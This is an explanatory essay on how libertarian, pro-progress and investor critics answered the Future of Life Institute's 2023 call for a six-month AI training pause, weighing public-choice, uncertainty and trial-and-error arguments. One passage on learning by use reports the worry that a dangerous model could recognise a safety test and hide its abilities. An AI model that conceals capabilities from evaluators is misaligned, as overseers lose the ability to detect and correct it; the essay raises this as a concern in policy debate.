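# How libertarians, pro-progress writers and technology investors answered the 2023 call for a six-month AI pause

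## What the letter asked for and who answered it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by researchers, executives and public figures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press on 29 March. Libertarian economists, writers at free-market think tanks and technology investors were among the quickest to reject it. They argued that nobody could run such a pause well or end it on time, and that it would help China and delay large benefits.

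OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 on 14 March. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. ChatGPT had appeared only the previous November, and competitors were rushing out their own products. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, and Google had released a chatbot called Bard. FLI's letter described the laboratories as caught in "an out-of-control race".

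### The text

The letter runs to about a page and a half. It begins with the risks, phrased as questions. Should people let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda? Should they automate every job, build minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation? The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supported the letter in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, an early survey of the reactions, but complained that this list combines two worries that need very different remedies, one about misinformation and lost jobs and the other about AI taking over or killing everyone. He granted that a pause meant mostly to protect jobs would be a terrible proposal. Much of the later disagreement comes from readers responding to different worries on the list.

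The request is narrow. It covers training runs, the long and costly computations that produce a new model, but not the use or refinement of existing models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, stressed that only a very small group of developers had the means to carry out the training it wanted paused. By thezvi's estimate, at most four organisations could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 in the following six months.

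The letter did not define "more powerful". Kahn (2023) pointed this out in Fortune magazine's first-day report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the same complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In the FAQ, FLI proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not give a figure.

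The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Kahn pointed out that the text gives no method of verification. Because it was to include all key actors, FLI was proposing a coordinated pause, in which all the leading developers stop together. Arguments against a unilateral pause, in which one firm or country stops while the others carry on, do not automatically count against FLI's proposal.

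The letter called on governments only as a fallback. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", a halt imposed by law. The letter did not define "quickly" or specify which governments should act or what powers they should use. Whether readers take the letter as a request to companies or a demand for state control depends on whether they think a handful of companies could reach an agreement themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for early work on deep learning, wrote on Twitter that there was no realistic way to carry out the plan without government enforcement.

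The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase used in criminal courts. A footnote cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a weaker test that many products with known dangers would pass. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", with more confidence needed the larger the possible effects. This requirement was thezvi's biggest worry about the text. He thought the burden of proof came close to a ban in practice, and would have preferred to test only whether people could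 contain the system and whether it threatened humanity's survival.

The letter based its timing on a statement by OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI responded, "That point is now."

Alongside the pause, the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to build a set of lasting institutions:

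- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- bodies to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

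None of these had an end date, and the Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that the work would take longer than six months. The letter therefore combined a short pause with a permanent programme of regulation, and many free-market readers cared more about the regulation.

The letter also stated that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Research would shift to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and society would enjoy a long "AI summer" with the tools it already had. To show that societies can hold back a technology, the letter listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible) and eugenics. Those examples don't fit a six-month pause well, because restraints on cloning and germline changes have lasted for decades. An example in FLI's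 FAQ fits better. In the 1970s, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and resumed work under them.

### The signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, both signed. So did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the economist Daron Acemoglu, three research scientists at Google's DeepMind laboratory and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several founders of technology companies also signed, among them Tallinn,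 Evan Sharp of Pinterest and Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Nobody from OpenAI signed, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

Musk's signature drew the most attention and suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and been its largest early donor, left its board in 2018 and later criticised its shift toward profit. Some people concluded he wanted to slow a competitor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had not helped draft the letter, though the Musk Foundation is a major donor to FLI.

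Published counts of the signatures disagree. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March and Reuters more than 1,800 on 31 March. Yet Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, also dated 31 March, claimed over 30,000, while a copy of the letter that FLI made on 5 May gives 27,565. The small figures probably include only the names on public display, and the large ones everyone who had filled in the form. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, quoted a notice on the letter's page saying that FLI was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up. Later totals vary less. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary post by FLI's executive director, gave more than 30,000, and FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026.

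Those checks failed at first. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release date, and pranksters added names. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then turned up again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. VICE reported false entries for the Chinese president Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. In ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, LeCun denied signing the letter and said, "I disagree with its premise."

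The forged signatures embarrassed FLI, but its main supporters remained the same because the institute had directly confirmed the names at the top of the list. Some of the real signatories were still lukewarm. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed the letter and then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

### A second text on the same day

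On 29 March TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about smarter-than-human AI for two decades. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought FLI was asking for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics often answered the letter and the article together, so their complaints about force or a permanent ban may be about his plan rather than the six-month pause.

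### The critics

The economists who responded were mostly libertarians. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, whom thezvi called the de facto leader of the opposition, argued that a temporary pause would not stay temporary. His colleague Robin Hanson also opposed the letter. He saw little risk from AI at that stage and said that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety.

Only some of the policy writers can be called libertarian. The magazine Reason is libertarian. The R Street Institute and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) are free-market think tanks, and AEI has a long conservative tradition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) favours rapid innovation but is not libertarian, since it also supports public spending on research and an active industrial policy. Its Center for Data Innovation was among the first to respond. The press report reproduced in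 ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) describes the center as an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google. All three companies had an interest in the outcome. The center's director, Daniel Castro, said that the signatories had no evidence for an unprecedented existential risk (a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became the best-known critic among the investors. He and several of the policy writers are also "pro-progress," meaning they treat faster technological and economic growth as a central goal of policy. Many people who are not libertarians share this view.

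LeCun, Ng and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also objected, though they belong to none of these camps. Ng praised AI's uses in education, health care and food, and said a government pause would be "awful innovation policy". But thezvi noted that he also favoured rules on transparency and auditing.

Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cited a paper on the hazards of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Mitchell, and all three rejected that use of their work. They wanted attention on harms already happening, such as bias, exploited labour and the concentration of power. They did not oppose regulation as such, so their rejection of the letter does not support the free-market case.

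The main replies came in this order:

- **27 March 2023:** Cowen argues on his blog against slowing AI down, two days before the letter reaches the press. A direct reply to the letter follows within days.
- **29 March:** Castro warns that a pause would let China gain an advantage. Ng calls the proposal "a terrible idea" on Twitter.
- **30 and 31 March:** Yudkowsky defends his article against libertarians who had described his call for law and treaty as a call for violence. FLI publishes its FAQ.
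- **Late March and April:** Writers at Reason, R Street and AEI set out their objections.
- **April:** LeCun and Ng make their case together in an online discussion. Schmidt opposes the pause on the ground that it would benefit China.
- **June:** Andreessen publishes the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.

### The ideas behind the replies

Under the precautionary principle, people should hold back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. FLI's demand for confidence before development is a strong version of that rule. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose questions thezvi reprinted, asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio and the aeroplane. He also asked when people who had adopted the principle would ever be allowed to drop it.

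Under the opposite default, permissionless innovation, anyone may build and sell a new technology without asking first, and courts, regulators and the makers deal with harms as they appear. This works when people can survive a mistake and correct it. Much of the dispute over which default to choose stems from disagreement about whether AI meets that condition. Signatories who feared extinction denied that people would get that chance with AI, whereas most of the free-market critics expected its failures to resemble those of earlier technologies.

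Public choice is the branch of economics that explains government decisions by the incentives of politicians, officials and interest groups. On this view, a moratorium creates officials whose budgets depend on its continuing, and it may benefit the leading firms by keeping rivals from catching up. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who was not a free-market writer and wanted more attention to present harms, also told his followers that he suspected the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. thezvi answered Cowen that the proposed pause was not a government programme. That was true of the voluntary agreement FLI asked for first, but not of the moratorium it wanted if that agreement failed.

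## The economists' objection: a temporary pause would not stay temporary

Tyler Cowen replied to the letter in *The permanent pause?*, a post of less than a page, mostly questions, on his economics blog Marginal Revolution. He quoted FLI's list of lasting institutions and conceded that few people oppose most of them, but he doubted that anyone could build them well. He asked whether regulation had ever worked so well, even in areas simpler than AI, and how long it would all take. He also asked how well the signatories expected Congress to handle foreign policy, the next debt ceiling fight or building permit reform. He added drily that the new AI regulator might turn out as good as the CDC, the American public health agency.

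The letter doesn't mention public choice. Cowen thought this was a serious gap because politicians and officials would run whatever resulted from the letter. He recalled an old Washington saying that in politics there is "nothing so permanent as the temporary".

### How a pause might become permanent

The post did not explain how a six-month pause would become permanent. A few days later, in the 3 April Bloomberg column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) described how this could happen. In this scenario, the laboratories announce a voluntary pause, and the announcement alone draws attention from regulators and Congress, and perhaps investigations. The issue becomes politically polarised. Someone then has to decide what proof would allow training to resume, and the delay continues because nobody has agreed on any. Cowen also expected the pause to drive talent out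 of some of America's most innovative companies and damage national security, while accomplishing very little.

The column partly answers thezvi's objection that the pause was not a government programme, because Cowen argues that the government would get involved even if no one asked it to.

Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) approvingly quoted Bloomberg's editors, who worried more about public attitudes than about officials. They doubted that six months would slow AI much and saw little harm in a brief halt that made people think about safety. But they expected the pause to grow into a general opposition to progress, because nobody can be fully confident that a technology will have only good effects. This reasoning is a little unfair to the letter, which allowed for manageable risks.

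Public choice theory does not clearly support the forecast that a temporary pause would not stay temporary. The theory predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will usually beat a large public with little at stake. In 2023 the groups with the most at stake were the laboratories, their investors and the businesses building on their models, and a long halt would have cost them a lot of money. The leading firms might have welcomed licensing rules that kept newcomers out, but a cap at the level of GPT-4 would have let weaker rivals catch up. So the best-organised lobby would probably have wanted the pause to end.

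Cowen's own account of Washington also gives reason to doubt that a pause would become permanent. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he wrote that there was "remarkably little panic" there about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He argued that regulators were not going to ban language models, because the models were popular and cheap to run, had business and military uses, did not disgust ordinary people as cloning does, and were already in the hands of several institutions. It is hard to believe both that politicians have no desire to stop AI and that they would extend a pause indefinitely. The pause itself might make them want to stop AI, but that makes permanence a possibility, not the expected result.

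The letter's standard, that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, better supports Cowen's worry. The letter called for independent experts to audit the safety protocols, but FLI did not say what test they should use to decide whether a system met that standard. thezvi compared the letter's burden of proof to the one American drug and nuclear regulators impose, and thought it even heavier. The biologists who halted recombinant DNA work in the 1970s did resume it, but under agreed rules.

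People who wanted a pause disagreed about when it should end. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson wrote that he thought Yudkowsky's followers would consider it safe to build larger systems only when people understood AI deeply enough to explain its safety mathematically. thezvi would have settled for a set of very robust checks showing that systems were nowhere near a dangerous level. The first condition might take decades to meet, while the second might take months. If a pause began before anyone had chosen between them, it could easily drag on, even if every official involved acted in good faith.

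A long pause might also be hard to lift for a technical reason. Computing power would keep accumulating, and developers who used all of it at once when training resumed might produce a sudden jump in capability. People call this a compute overhang. thezvi accepted the concern for much longer pauses but thought six months was too short for it to matter. If he was right, restarting becomes more dangerous the longer the pause lasts, so each extension makes the next one easier to defend.

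### Whether the letter needed more detail

Cowen complained that the letter offered no concrete, workable recommendations. thezvi replied that nobody expects a two-page open letter to analyze political economy. He compared the complaint to refusing to call for a ceasefire and a peace conference until the two sides have settled their future trade agreement. FLI addressed its first request to the few laboratories able to train a stronger model, and they could have agreed to it without a vote in Congress. thezvi also argued that if good institutions take a long time to build, that is hardly a reason to start later.

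This is a good answer about the letter's form, since a first step can be worth taking before anyone has designed the second. But it does not supply the missing condition for restarting, which the first step should include because a firm that agrees to stop needs to know what would allow it to resume. On enforcement, thezvi conceded that a government-imposed halt would have very serious downsides, including extreme powers of control and protection for the current leaders. He said only that the first six months would not have these downsides.

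Cowen asked whether developers could stop progress and still improve safety testing, and whether "those two goals" were really separable. He reasoned that people cannot fix the faults of systems they have not yet seen. The testing of GPT-4 gives evidence for and against his view. Before the release, OpenAI had ARC, a research group, check whether the model might pose an existential threat. By thezvi's account, the final model was substantially more capable than the version ARC tested, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI gave it plug-ins, which let it use outside tools. Cowen was right in the sense that ARC could not have tested abilities that did not yet exist. But testers had plainly fallen behind the existing model, and they could have used six months to catch up. By thezvi's estimate, a much better test would have cost a tiny fraction of the model's training cost.

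### Who counts as an expert

Cowen also suggested in Marginal Revolution that the letter's signatories, by ignoring political economy, had given some evidence that they were not good at predicting the future. This inference is weak because it relies on what a short text leaves out. It is also in tension with his claim, two days before the letter reached the press, that nobody is good at predicting the effects of radical technologies.

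He also complained that the signers came from too few fields. "Where were the clergy, the politicians, the historians, and so on?" he asked in Marginal Revolution, and he compared their confidence with that of the public health authorities during the pandemic. The complaint is mistaken if taken literally, because the historian Harari and the politician Yang had both signed, but it is fairer as a remark about the balance of the famous names. thezvi thought it odd to demand that experts assemble a broad political coalition before asking other experts to do something.

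In May Cowen developed the point in a column that the Star Tribune carried. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google and was warning about misinformation, mass unemployment and worse. Cowen questioned whether Hinton's knowledge of the technology extends to society. He argued that many AI systems will interact and may check and balance one another as human institutions do, so modeling their interaction requires social science as well as computer science. He cited Albert Einstein, who in 1939 urged President Roosevelt to build nuclear weapons and in 1954 said that the world would be better off without them. Cowen wrote that most Americans have so far accepted the trade-offs.

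The argument works well against a computer scientist's forecast of unemployment. It works less well on whether people can control a system once they have trained it, which is a largely technical question. It also doesn't show that economists should make the decision, and Cowen admitted that the debate was still largely about priors, the beliefs people hold before they look at the evidence. His own were that decentralised societies are fairly robust, the world has survived technological upheavals before, nations will always compete, and intellectuals convince themselves too easily that doom is coming. He thought that intelligence has many dimensions and is not the dominant force in human affairs, so even a very impressive AI would probably lack some of the skills needed to destroy or enslave people. He concluded that safety comes from building things and dealing with problems along the way,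 "sometimes even in a hurried fashion".

He also wanted a systematic cost-benefit analysis that would count the asteroids AI might help deflect and the cancers it might help cure. The request was reasonable, but he did not offer one himself. The request also fits badly with his essay of 27 March, in which he had argued that nobody can see far enough ahead to make such an analysis.

### Uncertainty as a reason to go ahead

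That essay, Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), contains his most general argument. Cowen began with the observation that almost all living Americans have spent their lives in an unusual calm. Their country dominated much of the world, and no technology radically changed how people lived. He thought that AI was about to end the technological calm and that wars might soon end the political one. He did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

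1. Nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would bring.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including the ones that end in extinction.
3. Long arguments about doom create an illusion of predictability, because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together.
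4. The calm will end whatever people decide about AI, so nobody can choose to stay in it.
5. To stop AI is therefore also a gamble, and one that may bring nothing in return.
6. To go ahead offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China.
7. So people should "take the plunge".

Cowen supported safety research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, presented the essay as a call for humility about what anyone can know. Humility accounts for the first three steps but is not enough to reach the seventh.

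Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog on reasoning and risk, attacked this part of the essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of reasoning that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He then looked for a better version of the argument but rejected all three he tried.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill all of humanity, so one should assume a very low chance until someone shows otherwise. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would call it safe just because no starship has ever killed anyone. Past cases don't settle the question for AI either, because people can choose which cases to count. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near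 zero. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander's account of evolution is rough, but he needed it only to show how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison.

Or perhaps the idea was that extinction has a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possibilities. Alexander replied that inventing more alternatives can make any outcome look improbable. Listing scientists, missionaries and uranium traders as possible crews for the starship does not make the ship any safer. Counting scenarios gives a sensible answer only if they are equally specific and equally likely.

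In the last version, anything that nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander recalled the doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, though they also had no evidence that it could not. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put it at 5 to 10%, and challenged Cowen to replace "distant possibility" with a number.

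In Marginal Revolution, Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation". He wrote that Alexander had ignored his point that AI was coming anyway, the argument about China, and the need to see more progress before anyone could make AI safer. He said Alexander had also overlooked historical reasoning, Friedrich Hayek's work on the limits of what any planner can know, and Knightian uncertainty. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, refers to situations in which people cannot assign odds to the outcomes.

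Cowen was right about the text. Alexander quoted the passage about distant possibilities and then skipped to the one about the plunge, leaving out the paragraphs that contain steps 4 to 6. Cowen's appeal to Knight also has some force. Alexander had claimed that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But that figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios. If there is no neutral way to divide them, total ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies 1%.

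None of this justifies step 2. Many different scenarios could end in extinction, so each can be unlikely without extinction being unlikely overall. If people cannot put odds on the future of AI, they cannot call extinction improbable or a good result probable. Yet Cowen, who was agnostic about the pessimists' forecasts, was fairly confident of his own, writing in the same essay that the good would considerably outweigh the bad.

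The version of the objection that survives is that nobody can choose a safe, unchanging world, so one has to compare the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of holding back. This is true, and it is a fair correction to anyone who treats a halt as free of risk. But the comparison still has to be made, and the result depends on what AI would bring, whether other countries would build it anyway, and how much people could learn by waiting. Cowen anticipated the reply that no sensible person boards a plane that may be unable to land. He answered that people will face the uncertainty in any case. Critics pointed out that even someone who must eventually fly should work on the plane first.

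The surviving version also has little bearing on a six-month pause. Briefly delaying a few training runs is not an attempt to keep the world as it was, and nearly all the benefits would still arrive, somewhat later. The essay counts against FLI's proposal only if the pause becomes permanent, so it depends on the post and the column's claim that it would, for which there was little evidence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who shared part of Cowen's outlook, drew a different conclusion. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he rejected both a complete shutdown and simply going ahead, and compared them to the two loud camps of the pandemic, one for endless lockdown and one for letting the virus spread. He proposed an equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for vaccines, devoted to alignment. He did not favour the letter. According to thezvi, he thought that a six-month pause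 would do nothing and that demanding one so early was crying wolf, which would make later warnings less credible. Cowen praised Aschenbrenner's writing on alignment in the same post in which he complained about Alexander.

### Robin Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson reached the same verdict as Cowen without relying on public choice. As thezvi reported, he argued that the risk was low and that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". The two reasons are independent. A pause has drawbacks and almost no benefit if the risk is small. Even if the risk is large, six months is too short when the aim is to be sure of safety, because nobody had reason to expect certainty by October.

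Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky on the second point. But they disagreed about the danger, so Yudkowsky concluded that the world should stop for much longer and Hanson concluded that it should not stop. In Hanson's view, a pause would become permanent because of its stated purpose. Even honest and competent officials would have to keep it going if they were told to wait for a guarantee.

The objection is fair to FLI's text, which uses the word "ensure." It is much weaker against the more modest aim of lowering a risk without removing it, because six months of work on tests and agreements can help with that. thezvi defended the pause in those terms. He expected very little from the delay itself but valued it as practice in cooperation between the laboratories. He thought that six weeks would accomplish nothing and that nobody would agree to six years.

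Hanson also ran a poll on the question, and thezvi judged that most respondents were opposed. They were largely Hanson's followers, so the poll is weak evidence of wider opinion.

### Jobs as a reason to pause

The economist Adam Ozimek, whom thezvi cited with approval, responded to the letter's question about automating every job. He objected to using job protection as a reason for a pause.

Cowen argued in the Star Tribune that machines that free people from old work have been one of the main sources of material progress. The American economy was already highly automated and at full employment. If AI did throw people out of work, the government could extend social protection to them while they moved to other jobs, and would not need to halt the technology. Michael Strain made a similar case in April in Project Syndicate's *Kill the Chatbots?*, writing that the right response to economic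 disruption "is not to stop the clock". He suggested larger earnings subsidies for people without college degrees and proposed that community colleges teach workers to use AI (Project Syndicate, 2023).

These are good reasons not to pause for the sake of employment, at least for six months, which is too short to retrain a workforce or save many jobs. They do not bear on the argument from existential risk, which was why Jaan Tallinn endorsed the letter. Max Tegmark played down the question of jobs, as thezvi noted, but FLI had raised it in the letter, so it was reasonable for economists to answer it.

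### Cowen's position in 2026

Three years later, Cowen had not changed his mind. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, his 15 March column for The Free Press, Cowen (2026) granted that the government would be tempted to slow AI, but he opposed doing so because America's enemies would not do the same. He also rejected state ownership of the industry, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the same title (2026). Aschenbrenner had by then predicted that the AI companies would in effect become part of a government-led national security project.

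The summary also notes that Cowen left open how much say voters should have over AI if speed matters so much. His 2023 case raises the same difficulty, because keeping a technology away from politicians also keeps it away from the people who elect them. FLI had written that such decisions should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". Public choice theory gives reasons to expect bad decisions from governments, but it does not show that the heads of a few companies, who have strong incentives of their own, would decide better.

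In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, where developers train and run AI. Koopman and Frazier answered in *The problem with pausing data centers* with a public choice argument much like Cowen's. They wrote that a halt to construction is a halt to AI, and that it gives no extra time for safety but "just rations progress through politics". The objection fits this bill better than FLI's letter, because Congress would impose the halt without first trying for a voluntary agreement.

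## The think-tank objection: regulate uses and learn by trial and error

Cowen's main question was who would run a pause. Writers at free-market magazines and think tanks were more concerned that people are bad at predicting what a new technology will do. They argued that people learn by using it, making mistakes and correcting them, that existing law already covers many of the harms that appear along the way, and that legislators can write new rules for the rest. They concluded that governments should regulate uses of AI in response to harms that have happened, and leave its development alone.

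This conclusion rests mainly on the claim that people discover a system's faults mostly by using it. If they do, a halt to building new systems also halts much of the learning about how to make them safe. Poor foresight alone would not support the conclusion, because it weakens hopeful forecasts as much as frightening ones, as the quarrel over Cowen's essay showed.

### A list of failed prophecies

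The science correspondent of Reason, Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*, replied to the letter on 30 March. FLI wanted developers to build powerful systems only when confident about their effects, and he thought this "amounts to a requirement for nearly perfect foresight". People had once expected moon colonies in the 1970s, electricity mostly from nuclear power, rising unemployment from microelectronics and 10 million driverless cars on the roads. None of it had happened. He named some of the gloomier prophets in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), an article for the magazine's July issue:

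- **Bertrand Russell**, the philosopher, said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
- **Paul Ehrlich**, a biologist, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s.
- **S. Dillon Ripley**, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast two years later that 75 percent of living animal species would be extinct before 2000.
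- **Colin Campbell**, a petroleum geologist, warned in 2002 that oil production would soon peak, with war, starvation and possibly human extinction to follow.

Bailey concluded that people should take fears about AI with a grain of salt. The list supports even this modest conclusion less than he thought. Russell gave survival one chance in four, so survival does not refute him. Bailey's two articles put Campbell's peak at different dates, 2006 in March and around 2022 in the July issue, and the later date had only just passed when he wrote. Forecasts of human extinction can also only have a record of failure, since nobody would be left to record a success, so the record would look the same to anyone able to read it whether the risk had been small or large.

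Ehrlich's mistake about famine and Campbell's about oil are also little evidence about AI, because they were reasoning about different causes. False alarms should lower trust in the person who raised them, and perhaps in others who reason the same way, but neither Ehrlich nor Campbell wrote FLI's letter.

A September 2026 Blaze Media column, *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build*, opposed a proposal by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the most advanced AI work. It drew a closer comparison, with GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company at first released only a weaker GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the strongest one to send spam, impersonate others or invent news stories. The column observed that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization." This is better evidence than the famine forecasts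 because it concerns the same technology and some of the same people. But the worries the column describes did not depend on expecting civilisation to end. By withholding the strongest version, OpenAI was also following the cautious method that Bailey later praised.

### Learning by use

Bailey cited OpenAI as the example to follow. He quoted Sam Altman's plan to release weaker systems first and learn from them, so that the company would rarely have only "one shot to get it right". FLI had taken its line about independent review from the same OpenAI statement. Each side could find support there, because the company had written both that it would learn from releases and that a time might come to slow down. By planning to minimise one-shot situations, Altman also implicitly conceded to the signatories that they can occur.

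In his column for Project Syndicate, Michael Strain of AEI wrote that the right rules would become clearer once the technology was further along. As a small example of learning by use, he described asking ChatGPT for a few articles he had written about economics. It listed five that sounded plausible, but he had written none of them. He thought hospitals, law firms and newspapers would adopt the technology slowly because they would never accept such errors.

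Robin Hanson applied the same reasoning to regulation in Reason's May issue, and Bailey quoted him with approval. Hanson asked why anyone should design controls now, when future systems may fail in new ways that nobody knows much about yet. By contrast, thezvi thought that people who want to cooperate later must start now, even if it seems too early, because if they wait until it no longer seems too early, they will be too late.

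Trial and error works only if people notice an error, survive it and can still correct it. Strain's invented articles met these conditions because he saw the mistake at once, was not harmed by it and could stop using the program. The signatories who feared extinction were worried about failures that might not meet them. thezvi raised the possibility that a truly dangerous model would recognise a safety test and hide what it could do, in which case people would not notice the error in time. Trial and error worked for aeroplanes because engineers were still there to study each crash, but nobody would be left to study a disaster that killed everyone.

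In *No to the AI Pause* (2023), James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-progress newsletter Faster, Please!, objected to the precautionary principle itself. He feared that "better safe than sorry" would one day lead to a permanent pause, well short of artificial general intelligence. He asked how the pandemic would have gone if someone had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. He suggested that a pause in atomic weapons research in the 1930s might have prolonged the war in the Pacific into 1946.

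Both examples show that delay can cause deaths, but neither is good evidence for permissionless innovation. Regulators required clinical trials of the mRNA vaccines before the public could have them. A government built the bomb in secret during a war, and few people would want private firms to learn about nuclear weapons by trial and error.

### The law that already exists

The critics still favored some rules for AI. *Stop the AI Pause*, an R Street Institute essay of April 2023, is by Adam Thierer of R Street, Brent Orrell of AEI, and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, which is not a free-market think tank. The three had served together on an AI commission set up by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. They listed legal tools that already apply to AI: civil rights law, consumer protection rules, agencies' power to recall defective products, and sector-specific regulations.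 They argued that courts and regulators could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise".

Most of these tools apply to what someone does with a system. A bank that turns applicants away because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a clerk or a program made the choice. A firm that sells a dangerous product may have to withdraw it and compensate the people it injured. Under the common law, judges settle such disputes one at a time, and their decisions guide later cases. The three authors also pointed to voluntary guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released in January.

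Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) made much the same case, although Bloomberg's editors do not belong to the free-market camp. It argued that liability and consumer protection law already constrained the industry, and that companies had "every incentive" to make their products safe. Like FLI, it wanted governments to fund research into AI risks, and it also wanted lawmakers to make sure that companies were transparent. Its support is not entirely independent, because it linked to Thierer's own study of AI governance, and he thanked the editors for the link on the blog Technology Liberation Front.

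Daniel Castro explained how such an incentive works in an interview that Pethokoukis published alongside his essay. A bank whose program makes biased lending decisions either turns away good customers or lends to bad ones. It loses money either way, so it has a reason to fix the program. This argument holds when the firm bears the loss. When the loss falls on strangers, the firm has less reason to act, and only the threat of a lawsuit can restore the incentive. That threat works only if a victim can sue, the court can identify the defendant, and the defendant can pay the damages. Cases of discrimination, fraud and faulty cars usually meet those conditions, but a catastrophe that killed millions would not, because no company could pay for it.

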